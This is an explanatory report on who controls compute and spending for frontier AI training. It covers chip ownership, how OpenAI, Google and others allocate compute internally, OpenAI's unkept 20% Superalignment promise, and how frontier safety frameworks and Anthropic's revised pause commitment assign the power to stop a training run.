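# Who controls compute and spending for frontier AI training

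## What is being controlled, and how can it be withheld?

The models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude are trained in long computing jobs on specialised chips. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains models at or near the highest capability reached so far, needs hundreds of thousands of these chips, data centres with enough electricity to run them, and a budget of billions of dollars a year. The industry calls this computing capacity compute. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026), compute is the largest expense for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier.

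Compute is expensive and a few companies own most of it, so whoever controls it has some control over which models get built. Investors, chip makers, cloud companies, managers inside the developer and governments each hold part of that control. Contracts, company rules and law determine whether any of them can use their part alone, and for how long.

### Training, experiments and serving users

A training run is one continuous computing job that produces a model or substantially changes one. Thousands of chips process large amounts of text and other data, and after each batch the software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs come a little closer to the target. The final training run produces the model that the developer names and releases. Before that run, researchers conduct experiments at various scales, generate artificial training data and test which ideas work, as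 Denain and Wu explain in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026). They also train models that the company never releases. After a release, the chips are also used for inference, which means computing answers to users' requests.

Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute among these uses. The most detailed breakdown, for OpenAI in 2024, comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks chips, data centres and spending in the AI industry. Epoch AI started from press reports of OpenAI's own figures: $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's portion of a cost that OpenAI had spread over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion of research compute. Because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from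 research, Epoch AI combined the two into $5 billion of research and development (R&D).

Then they estimated the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5, they assumed 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. For example, 60,000 chips running for 120 days at $2 would cost about $350 million. The final runs of all the models that OpenAI released or announced in roughly the year to March 2025 cost a total of about $500 million, which is 9.6% of the spending on R&D compute and about 7% of everything OpenAI spent on compute in 2024.

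These figures are dated, and some were projections, because OpenAI showed the underlying documents to investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The pattern does not seem unique to OpenAI. Denain and Wu made the same calculation for two much smaller Chinese developers that had just listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange, and found shares of 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, both with wide error bars. They also caution that these are shares of spending. The final runs' share of the actual calculations is probably higher, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

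Newer figures are less detailed. According to Epoch's reading of reported figures, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. Anthropic put a larger share towards R&D in the first half of 2026. In *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), Tom's Hardware calculated from the IPO prospectus that at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use.

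Final training runs used only 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, so a ban on those runs alone would have left about nine-tenths of it free for preparing the next model. But that remainder also includes training runs for unreleased models, some of them possibly large. A rule covering every training run above a certain size could therefore restrict more than the 9.6%, though nobody outside OpenAI can say how much more.

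### Who uses the chips and who owns them

Developers use several makes of chip, so comparisons usually convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) defines it as a chip's peak number of simple arithmetic operations per second, divided by the figure for an H100 and multiplied by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures rated computing power, so a chip that is idle half the day still counts in full.

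The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). They cover the five US developers with the most compute, and they combine research, training and inference.

| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
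| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google, its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta, its parent company |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX, its parent company |

The intervals are wide because most of the inputs are indirect. OpenAI published its capacity in electrical power, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch's analysts converted gigawatts into chips. For Anthropic they relied mainly on a figure of 1.4 gigawatts from an OpenAI memo to investors, which is one competitor's guess about another. Google and Meta are harder still, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) makes plain: chip sales give a fair idea of what each parent company owns, but neither discloses how much of it goes to the frontier laboratory and how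 much to advertising, recommendation systems or, at Google, outside customers. DeepMind's share of Google's working chips could lie anywhere from 32% to 67%. Whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute is therefore an open question. (The same documentation gives SpaceXAI 635,000, a little above the announcement.)

Judging by the dates in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, these were still Epoch's latest estimates of use in late November 2026, but the companies have grown a great deal since the estimates were made. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (2026) by Epoch's Josh You, who put OpenAI's growth at three times a year. The order of the companies in the table may therefore have changed.

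The last column matters more for control than the ranking. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they depend on. By Epoch AI's count, five large US technology companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, and Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026).

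Much of this hardware is used for other work. The five medians in the table add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, against roughly 16 million in operation worldwide under the central assumption of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). A developer that loses one supplier can in principle look for capacity elsewhere, although the owners of that capacity already have uses for it. Renters can also become owners. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans data centres of its own. Even owners may not have full control, since some companies share their data centres with outside investors or pledge them as security for loans.

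### From money to a running job

Before a training run begins, somebody must provide the money, a supplier must agree to deliver, a data centre must be working, a manager must assign part of its capacity to the project, and somebody must start the job. In 2024, for example, the developer xAI began operating Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis, Tennessee, for its own models. SpaceX later acquired xAI and in May 2026 agreed to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100-equivalents) and part of the neighbouring Colossus 2.

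The first resource being controlled is funding. The SpaceX contract costs Anthropic $1.25 billion a month. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue from customers in the first half of 2026, and it also raises money from investors, including Amazon and Google. Investors and lenders can refuse to provide new money, and a developer's own board or chief executive can refuse to spend what it already has. At Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the parent company decides on funding. Where a government pays for the computing, a legislature has to approve the money.

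The next point of control is the supply contract. SpaceX could have kept Colossus 1 for itself or rented it to another customer, and any chip maker or cloud company has the same choice until it signs. Several of these suppliers also compete with the developers they supply. A government can also block supply at this point by forbidding the sale of certain chips to certain buyers.

A contract is of little use until there is a working data centre. Colossus 1 was already running, so Anthropic didn't have to wait for one. At a new site, technicians must install the chips, which took the cloud company CoreWeave about three months in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year. The site also needs electricity, which gives the utility and the grid operator some control. In June 2026 the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered all six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to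 justify or reform their rules for connecting large users, as IBTimes UK noted in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

Once the chips are running, the developer's managers set an internal quota for each team or project. Anthropic treats its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split. It also says that customers want more than it can supply, so a larger quota for training means turning some of them away. The quota covers only chips that the developer directs. When Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, OpenAI probably cannot move that capacity to research. Epoch's analysts estimate that this capacity is up to about a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet.

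Last, somebody has to start the job. Staff with access to the machines can decline to launch it, executives can forbid it, and a government can order a halt if the law gives it that power. A cloud company that owns the machines can physically cut the job off, whether or not its contract allows it.

How quickly a refusal takes effect and how much it costs depend on when it is made. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a supplier's refusal today may not reduce its training until well into the following year. A refusal to start a training job takes effect the same day, but the chips remain available for other work and still have to be paid for. Reuters reported, according to IBTimes UK, that about 80% of Anthropic's planned spending was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use.

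### Withholding, delaying and redirecting

Withholding a resource means refusing to supply it. For example, when the United States tightened its export controls on Nvidia's H20 chip, Nvidia's official exports to China stopped for a time, and Chinese developers could not buy the chips from Nvidia at any price.

Delaying a resource means postponing its use. In early 2025, many buyers of Nvidia's GB200 systems received their servers but waited months to use them because the racks overheated. Nobody chose that delay, and unintended delays are common. Tangermann, citing Bloomberg and the writer Ed Zitron, reported in *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad* that in spring 2026 roughly half of the data centres due to open in the United States faced delay or cancellation, largely because of electrical component shortages and costs. A late data centre is therefore weak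 evidence that anyone is holding it back, and someone who did want to hold it back could easily blame the shortages.

Redirecting a resource means putting it to a different use. SpaceX redirected the Colossus 1 chips, without moving them, from its own laboratory's work to a competitor's.

### Four questions about any refusal

A veto holder is a person or body whose refusal alone can stop a decision. One investor among twenty rarely holds a veto, because the company can turn to the other nineteen. The sole owner of the only large cluster available this year comes much closer to holding one.

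Veto holders need different grounds to act. A supplier may need to show a breach of contract, an official may need to find an imminent danger, and an investor who has made no commitment needs no reason.

The refusal lasts 30 days, about a fifth to a third of the 90 to 165 days that Epoch's analysts assumed for GPT-4.5's training run.

The effect of a deadline depends on what happens if nobody acts before it. Suppose a law lets an official freeze a training run for 30 days and gives the legislature a vote. The law could end the freeze on day 30 unless the legislature votes to extend it, or continue the freeze unless the legislature votes to end it. If the legislature never votes, the developer is free to resume training under the first rule, but the official's decision stands under the second.

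The rules for controlling and withholding money come from different sources for private and public funds. A company can set any default it likes in its own rules and contracts, within the general law. Statutes on public spending bind officials who handle money that a legislature has approved, but give nobody a say over a private developer's own budget.

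## Who divides the compute inside a developer?

Inside a private developer, executives decide how to divide the chips among research, product and safety teams. A team that gets none cannot do its work, however much money the company has raised. Outsiders know about these decisions mainly from interviews with executives, from staff who talked to reporters (often after leaving) and, since 2026, from the prospectuses that companies file before selling shares to the public.

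### OpenAI's budgets and requests

In an autumn 2025 podcast interview reported by Business Insider, OpenAI president Greg Brockman described how the company divided its compute. He said senior leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman and applications head Fidji Simo, split the total capacity between research and products. The chief scientist and the head of research then divided the research share among projects. A small operations team reassigned chips as jobs started and finished.

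Each level can divide only the compute that the level above has assigned to it. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, can favour one research project over another, but only within a total that he does not set alone.

OpenAI reassesses its compute budgets every quarter, as Kahn reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (2024). Between budget meetings, researchers with a new project can ask for "flex" compute, meaning chips beyond their team's budget. If executives refuse, the team has to work within its budget until the next quarter. Kahn's sources described one safety team's requests in 2023 and 2024. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, told the team that its requests had been refused, and other executives, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, took part in the decisions.

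In early 2026, OpenAI researchers still had to apply to top executives for computing "credits", according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times article based partly on interviews with ten current and former employees. People close to the company said that executives often refused credits to researchers who did not work on large language models, or gave them too few to test their ideas. Teams working on the image and video generators DALL-E and Sora also felt short of resources.

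Jerry Tworek, who had spent seven years at OpenAI and led its work on "reasoning" models, left in January 2026 after a dispute over resources. He wanted to study continuous learning, in which a model picks up new information over time without losing what it already knows. People close to him said that OpenAI's leaders rejected his appeals for more compute and staff, and that the dispute ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. People familiar with the dispute said Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought OpenAI's existing kind of model was more promising. On that account, Pachocki was doing his job as chief scientist, which is to choose between research bets, and Tworek had nobody else inside the company to turn to.

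OpenAI disputes the wider picture. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told the Financial Times that long-term, foundational research still accounted for most of the company's compute and investment. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate, based on reported figures, that all of OpenAI's R&D used about half of its compute in 2025. Chen may have meant most of the research share, or he may count much of the work on ChatGPT's models as foundational. The employees who complained also have a partial view, since people whose projects lost out are more likely than others to talk to a reporter.

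When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, Brockman told Kim in *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that the company had been short of compute for many years and that its "most intense internal conversations" were about how to allocate it.

Several people involved in this process left their posts in 2026. Simo, one of the two leaders Brockman had named at the top level, stepped down in July after medical leave and became an adviser, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The chief revenue officer, the former chief operating officer, and the heads of ethics and safety also announced their departures within weeks. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Brockman was becoming more involved at every level of the company.

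In October OpenAI also replaced its head of compute. Sachin Katti, who had run infrastructure and negotiated many of the supply deals, was to leave on 15 November. Uday Ruddarraju took over the compute organisation and reports directly to Brockman, according to India TV News' *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15*. Ruddarraju helped build the Colossus data centre at xAI before joining OpenAI. He told Bloomberg that he would have to spend more time on the commercial side, according to Mint's *Who is Uday Ruddarraju?*

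These changes put the people who build and run OpenAI's data centres under Brockman, but leave open who divides the capacity. Neither Axios nor India TV News names anyone to take over Simo's part in dividing it between research and products, so Brockman's influence over that split is an inference from his wider role. Neither outlet lists Pachocki or Chen, who sit one level down, among the departures.

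Commercial pressure may matter as much as who makes the decision. In December 2026 OpenAI's executives, worried about revenue growth before a planned share sale, told staff to treat revenue as their "North Star", according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users* (Yildirim, 2026). That instruction gives product teams a stronger argument the next time the leadership divides the compute, though it does not reallocate any chips by itself.

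### Three claims on each Google chip

Google's researchers also have to wait for compute, even though Google owns its chips and designs most of them. Google DeepMind needs the chips, called TPUs, to train and study models, the search business needs them to answer users' queries, and Google Cloud rents or sells them to outside customers, including DeepMind's competitor Anthropic. The Star's *Google's own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing*, a Bloomberg article from May 2026, describes this competition using accounts from current and former employees, some of whom said they felt they were losing chips to paying customers.

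In summer 2025 Andrew Dai, then at Google, photographed a board game in progress and asked Google's model Gemini who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. Dai wanted to build a model that understood images better, but he soon concluded that he would never get enough compute for it inside Google, and he left to found the company Elorian.

Google used to divide research compute much more loosely. At Google Brain, then one of its two AI laboratories, each researcher received credits to spend on chips in an internal market where prices moved with demand. Researchers pooled their credits for larger projects and used those of colleagues who were asleep or on holiday. In 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, which had a more top-down structure. Dai said Google still keeps a pool of compute for individual researchers, but the supply is tight whenever the company trains a large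 model. He added that researchers who want more now tend to propose short-term work that might go into the next version of Gemini, because it makes more sense to the leadership.

According to Dai, Google paused some research projects for about three months in 2024 because of a large training run. Some of the researchers abandoned their work, so for those projects the pause had the same effect as a refusal.

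Researchers can push back by leaving. When Anna Goldie, then at DeepMind, was about to start her own company, Google offered her more compute to stay. She left anyway, and said she has since found compute outside on a par with Google's offer. She also said that at Google she had to ask about ten layers of management for permission. Goldie and Dai both run companies that compete with Google for staff, so they have a reason to praise life outside it. Leaving also works only for people whom investors will fund (Goldie's company raised $335 million), and it does not change how Google divides its remaining compute.

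Google replied that it has a "rigorous, ongoing process" for assigning compute to its most important priorities, and that it balances customers' current needs against long-term research. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent Alphabet, has said that company leaders focus on making sure DeepMind has what it needs to build the most advanced models, because everything else Google does depends on them. He has also said Google is short of compute in the near term. Google Cloud's backlog, which is contracted work not yet recorded as revenue, had nearly doubled in one quarter to more than $460 billion.

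Pichai's priority is compatible with the researchers' complaints. If DeepMind uses most of its share to train Gemini, a researcher with an unrelated idea may get almost nothing even though the laboratory as a whole has plenty of compute. Signed contracts also limit how Pichai can reallocate compute later. Google can refuse a new customer, but it could breach a contract by taking back capacity it has promised to an existing one.

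In August 2026, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over DeepMind's daily operations and reports to Pichai, according to The Straits Times' *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (2026). A source with direct knowledge told Reuters that senior Google Cloud leaders welcomed Kavukcuoglu's appointment because they expected him to steer Gemini towards products, according to The Standard's *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role*.

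In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) wrote that Gemini and Google Cloud had fought over compute and that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had clearly won. They write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry, and their account of Google's internal politics is opinion. They infer the outcome from departures at DeepMind and from the large amounts of compute that Google has sold on long contracts to Gemini's competitors. Those sales show that Google was willing to give up a lot of capacity, but not that DeepMind's supply shrank, because Google's total compute was also growing. Epoch AI's estimated range for DeepMind's share is too wide to settle the question. Cloud leaders' approval of Kavukcuoglu fits the analysts' account, but it would also make sense if Google simply wanted its laboratory and sales staff to work together.

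### What is known of Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Meta

Anthropic does not disclose how it divides its shared pool of compute, but its prospectus indicates some of the pressures on that decision. New models bring in usage and revenue, so the company considers a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases necessary to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. When customers' demand exceeds the capacity Anthropic has bought in advance, the company can buy more at short notice, at a higher cost per unit, as Tom's Hardware noted. Its managers can therefore meet the extra demand without taking chips away from researchers, as long as there are chips available to rent.

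Anthropic's seven founders together hold one special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and four of them can decide an ordinary issue, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. But shareholders do not assign chips to projects, so outsiders can learn little from the founders' share about who would settle a dispute between, for example, a research team and the staff who serve business customers.

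SpaceXAI's parent company, SpaceX, has been more open about how it divides compute between its own laboratory and its tenants. In its prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX says that it can use its compute for its own AI products while renting some of it to others. At the time, it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2. Either SpaceX or Anthropic can end their rental agreements on 90 days' notice, although according to Tom's Hardware this applies only after initial periods that run to January and March 2027. After that, SpaceX's management could redirect the chips to its own laboratory in about three months. The quoted passage does not cover how the laboratory divides its share among projects.

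Kan and colleagues think that Meta, like SpaceX, rents out spare capacity at attractive prices while keeping the option to take it all back for its researchers, an option Google gave up when it signed long contracts. The analysts do not say who at Meta would decide to take it back. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so an executive who lost an argument with him over chips could not expect shareholders to overrule him.

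### Moving research chips to image generation

In March 2025 OpenAI released a new image generator in ChatGPT. It drew far more users than the company had planned for, and OpenAI didn't have enough compute to keep the service going. In a company video at the end of the year, Brockman said "we made some very painful decisions" to move a lot of compute from research to serving users. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* quotes him as calling this "sacrificing the future for the present".

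Brockman said "we" and did not name the people who decided. As he describes the process, senior leaders above the heads of research decide whether to move chips from research to products. Research leaders could argue against a move, but nothing in his description gives them a veto. The people who lost the chips had no contract with OpenAI guaranteeing them the chips, so the company owed them no notice or compensation.

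A developer can quickly shift compute from research to products because the same chips can run experiments or process users' requests. It doesn't need a supplier's agreement or a new data centre. Research compute can therefore serve as a reserve for the product side.

The effect of the shift on OpenAI is unclear because the company has not said how many chips it moved or for how long. By December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models on independent tests, and Altman had declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. Gizmodo suspected that Brockman's explanation was partly an excuse for falling behind. Brockman was also arguing for much larger investments in data centres, and describing painful shortages helps that argument. His statement is good evidence that the leadership took compute from research, but weak evidence that the loss caused OpenAI's later problems.

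### The promise of 20% for Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling future AI systems that might be more intelligent than all humans combined. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, led the team with the researcher Jan Leike. The company promised to give this work "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years".

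One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never set clear metrics for calculating the amount. The team did not know whether the promise meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the rest in the last.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the reading. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute in the first year and triples its fleet every year, close to the growth in OpenAI's compute spending that Epoch's Josh You estimated. Over four years, the fleet has 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units, which supply a total of 4,000 unit-years (one unit-year is one unit running for a year).

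| Reading of the promise | Units for the team in years 1 to 4 | Total (unit-years) | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the original fleet, every year | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 5% of the original fleet, every year | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 2% of the original fleet for three years, then the remaining 14% | 2, 2, 2, 14 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20% of the whole fleet as it grows | 20, 60, 180, 540 | 800 | 20% |

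A newspaper reader might take the last reading from the phrase "20% of its compute", and it would give the team 40 times as much compute as the second or third. The words "secured to date" count against it, because they tie the promise to what OpenAI had in July 2023. Even on the first reading, the most generous one that fits the wording, the team's share of the fleet would fall from 20% in the first year to less than 1% in the fourth.

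The word "secured" could also mean either only working chips or both those and chips that a supplier has agreed to deliver. If the developer in the example had already signed contracts for the 200 units arriving in the second year, its secured compute under the broader meaning would be 300 units, and the promised fifth would be 60.

According to the half-dozen people who spoke to Kahn, the team never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It had to rely on the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for flex compute. In December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

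These accounts are strong evidence that OpenAI did not keep the promise under the first reading, but weaker evidence under the others. A team due only 2% of the original fleet in its first year could receive far less than 20% without any breach. But OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after about ten months, before it could receive the larger amounts that a back-loaded promise would have brought.

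McGrew, Murati and other senior executives decided on the requests. Sutskever and Leike could object internally, and for a time Sutskever had the standing to do so. In November 2023, he voted as a board member to fire Altman, who returned within days. Sutskever left the board and never went back to work at the company. Kahn's sources said the team had lost its only member with enough political capital to argue for its compute. Five said the shortage got worse after that November, while another said it had existed from the start.

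Leike criticised OpenAI publicly only after resigning, when he wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute". Even former employees had a financial reason to stay silent, because OpenAI's separation agreements allowed it to take back their vested shares if they criticised the company. Altman said that OpenAI had never used this clause, that he had not known about it and that the company was changing its paperwork.

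OpenAI moved the roughly 25 remaining members of the team to other work. Altman and Brockman then described an approach to safety that put more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical work about future ones. In the summer of 2024 Altman restated the promise on X as at least 20% of computing resources for safety efforts "across the entire company". This version no longer reserved any compute for one team. Routine pre-release product testing could count towards the 20%, and so could work OpenAI would have done anyway.

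Such a promise would be enforceable only if it stated an amount and a period, defined which work counts, and gave an outsider the right to check the figures and demand the missing chips. Developers' more recent figures report compute use but don't guarantee any. In August 2026 OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The match with the 2023 number is a coincidence, since the monitoring is part of operating the models, whereas the Superalignment team wanted chips for research.

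Anthropic published a narrower measurement. In one sample week in July 2026, safety received 6% of the compute that the company used for AI R&D, and 12% of the part of that R&D that AI systems drove. That week may not be representative of the whole year, and Anthropic has not promised to keep the share from falling. In its prospectus, Anthropic does not disclose how much it spends on safety research, but it warns investors that this research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled staff.

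### Tesla's chips for X and xAI

Elon Musk redirected chips from the carmaker Tesla to his social media company, X. In June 2024, CNBC reported on internal emails at Nvidia. According to a December 2023 memo, Musk had given X priority over Tesla, and 12,000 H100 chips intended for Tesla were going to X instead. In exchange, Tesla would get 12,000 chips that X had ordered for delivery in January and June 2024. CNBC reported that the swap would delay Tesla's receipt of more than $500 million worth of chips by months, and that X and xAI, Musk's AI developer, benefited.

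Tesla therefore faced a delay, since replacement chips were on their way. Musk answered that Tesla had nowhere to switch on the first batch, and that the chips would have sat in a warehouse while the company finished extending its Texas factory. If so, the exchange may have done Tesla very little harm. But a place in Nvidia's delivery queue was valuable in itself at the time, and Tesla gave up its earlier place to a company in which Tesla shares gave their holders no stake.

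Musk ran Tesla and controlled both X and xAI, so he was on both sides of the exchange. Nvidia could have insisted on the original deliveries, but it was selling the same number of chips either way. Tesla's board had the strongest grounds to object, because directors owe their duties to Tesla and its shareholders, not to the chief executive's other companies. Some shareholders sued Musk and the board in Delaware in June 2024, alleging that he had founded xAI as a competitor and diverted talent and resources to it. They filed about six months after the Nvidia memo, too late for a court to keep the chips from going to X.

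## Who inside a developer can stop a training run?

Executives usually move chips from one project to another for commercial or scientific reasons. Developers also have written policies, called frontier safety frameworks, for models that may be too dangerous to train or release. These frameworks typically list dangerous abilities to test for, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping someone make a biological weapon. They set a threshold for each ability and describe the protections a model above it needs.

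A framework gives someone the power to stop a training run only if it covers training as well as release, and it limits top management only if someone else can apply it.

### What the frameworks leave open

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company with a low score may still be careful in practice.

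Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they wrote about pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say or a veto. Only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive responsible for risk. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 mentioned a similar role, while the frameworks of the other eight, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, had no such role. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

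An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the first three policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. All three set conditions for halting development and deployment if the company's protections were not good enough. But a condition has little force until someone has the job of deciding that the company has met it. Where a policy gives nobody that job, the decision falls to the ordinary management hierarchy, which leads up to Sundar Pichai at Google DeepMind, Mark Zuckerberg at Meta and the management of SpaceX at SpaceXAI. Under the 2025 policies, a safety researcher at any of these last three companies who wanted to stop a run would probably have had to persuade the same managers who assign the chips. The companies may have revised their policies since then.

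California's SB-53 gives the frameworks some legal weight. Large frontier developers must publish one and can be fined up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation is still unclear. If a company has written only that it "may consider" a pause, continuing the run would hardly violate that wording. The fine is also small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that a large run can cost.

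### OpenAI's advisers, executives and board committee

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the High risk level restricts only a model's release, which requires adequate safeguards. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs adequate safeguards during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical level while it worked out those safeguards.

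OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of the company's safety leaders, reviews whether safeguards are good enough. It can recommend approval, further tests or stronger protections, but OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, according to the company's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Leadership can reject the advice, so if the group recommended stopping a run and Sam Altman's team disagreed, the run could continue unless the board stepped in.

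The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, oversees these decisions through its Safety and Security Committee. In 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed OpenAI's plan to reorganise its business. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Under OpenAI's understandings with the two states, the committee can require protective measures, up to and including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own thresholds would permit the release.

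On paper, the committee can veto a release. Its power over training is much vaguer, because "oversight" of the leadership's decisions could mean anything from reading a report afterwards to ordering a run to stop.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses to comply with SB-53 and the European Union's code of practice for AI. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk is too high. If the risk is acceptable, the model "may be approved for continued development and internal use". That implies that somebody could refuse approval for continued development, but OpenAI does not promise in this framework to stop training if the risk is too high. Because OpenAI has designated this document as its framework under SB-53, it may be harder to fine the company for breaking the training promise in its older *Preparedness Framework*.

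OpenAI described its process again in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A model must now pass one safety review before employees can use it outside research and another before its public release. OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, which allows for decisions that neither body sees. Because the safety reviews take place between stages, they also don't stop a run that is still in the research stage.

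Two days earlier, Bonta had sued OpenAI over how it develops and tests its models. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The suit relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. If Bonta wins, a court could impose restrictions on OpenAI's training that its leadership could not waive.

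### Anthropic's changed promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined capability levels and the protections each required, and committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's announcement at the time, quoted in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 was somewhat more flexible. If the company could not install certain required safeguards immediately, it could reduce the risk by other means until they were ready.

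In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic (2026) said the new version was meant to keep what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent. Anthropic now publishes safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. According to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses*, Anthropic will still keep the original commitments if it has a substantial lead over its competitors.

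Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, told Transformer that the company had made its first commitments alone, hoping that a treaty or legislation would follow, and that neither had. He argued that if Anthropic stopped training while others continued, it would lose its credibility on AI risk and its ability to study the most advanced models. On this view, a pause by one company also does little for public safety if its competitors release equally dangerous models.

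Holden Karnofsky, who helped come up with the idea of such policies, argued that if a finding that a model is dangerous automatically stops its training, the people who assess the model come under pressure not to make that finding. He wrote that Anthropic's old commitments had created this pressure. He also thought the policy's goals were too ambitious to be useful, and compared this to a runner who trains for a world record and does worse than one who tries to beat his personal best.

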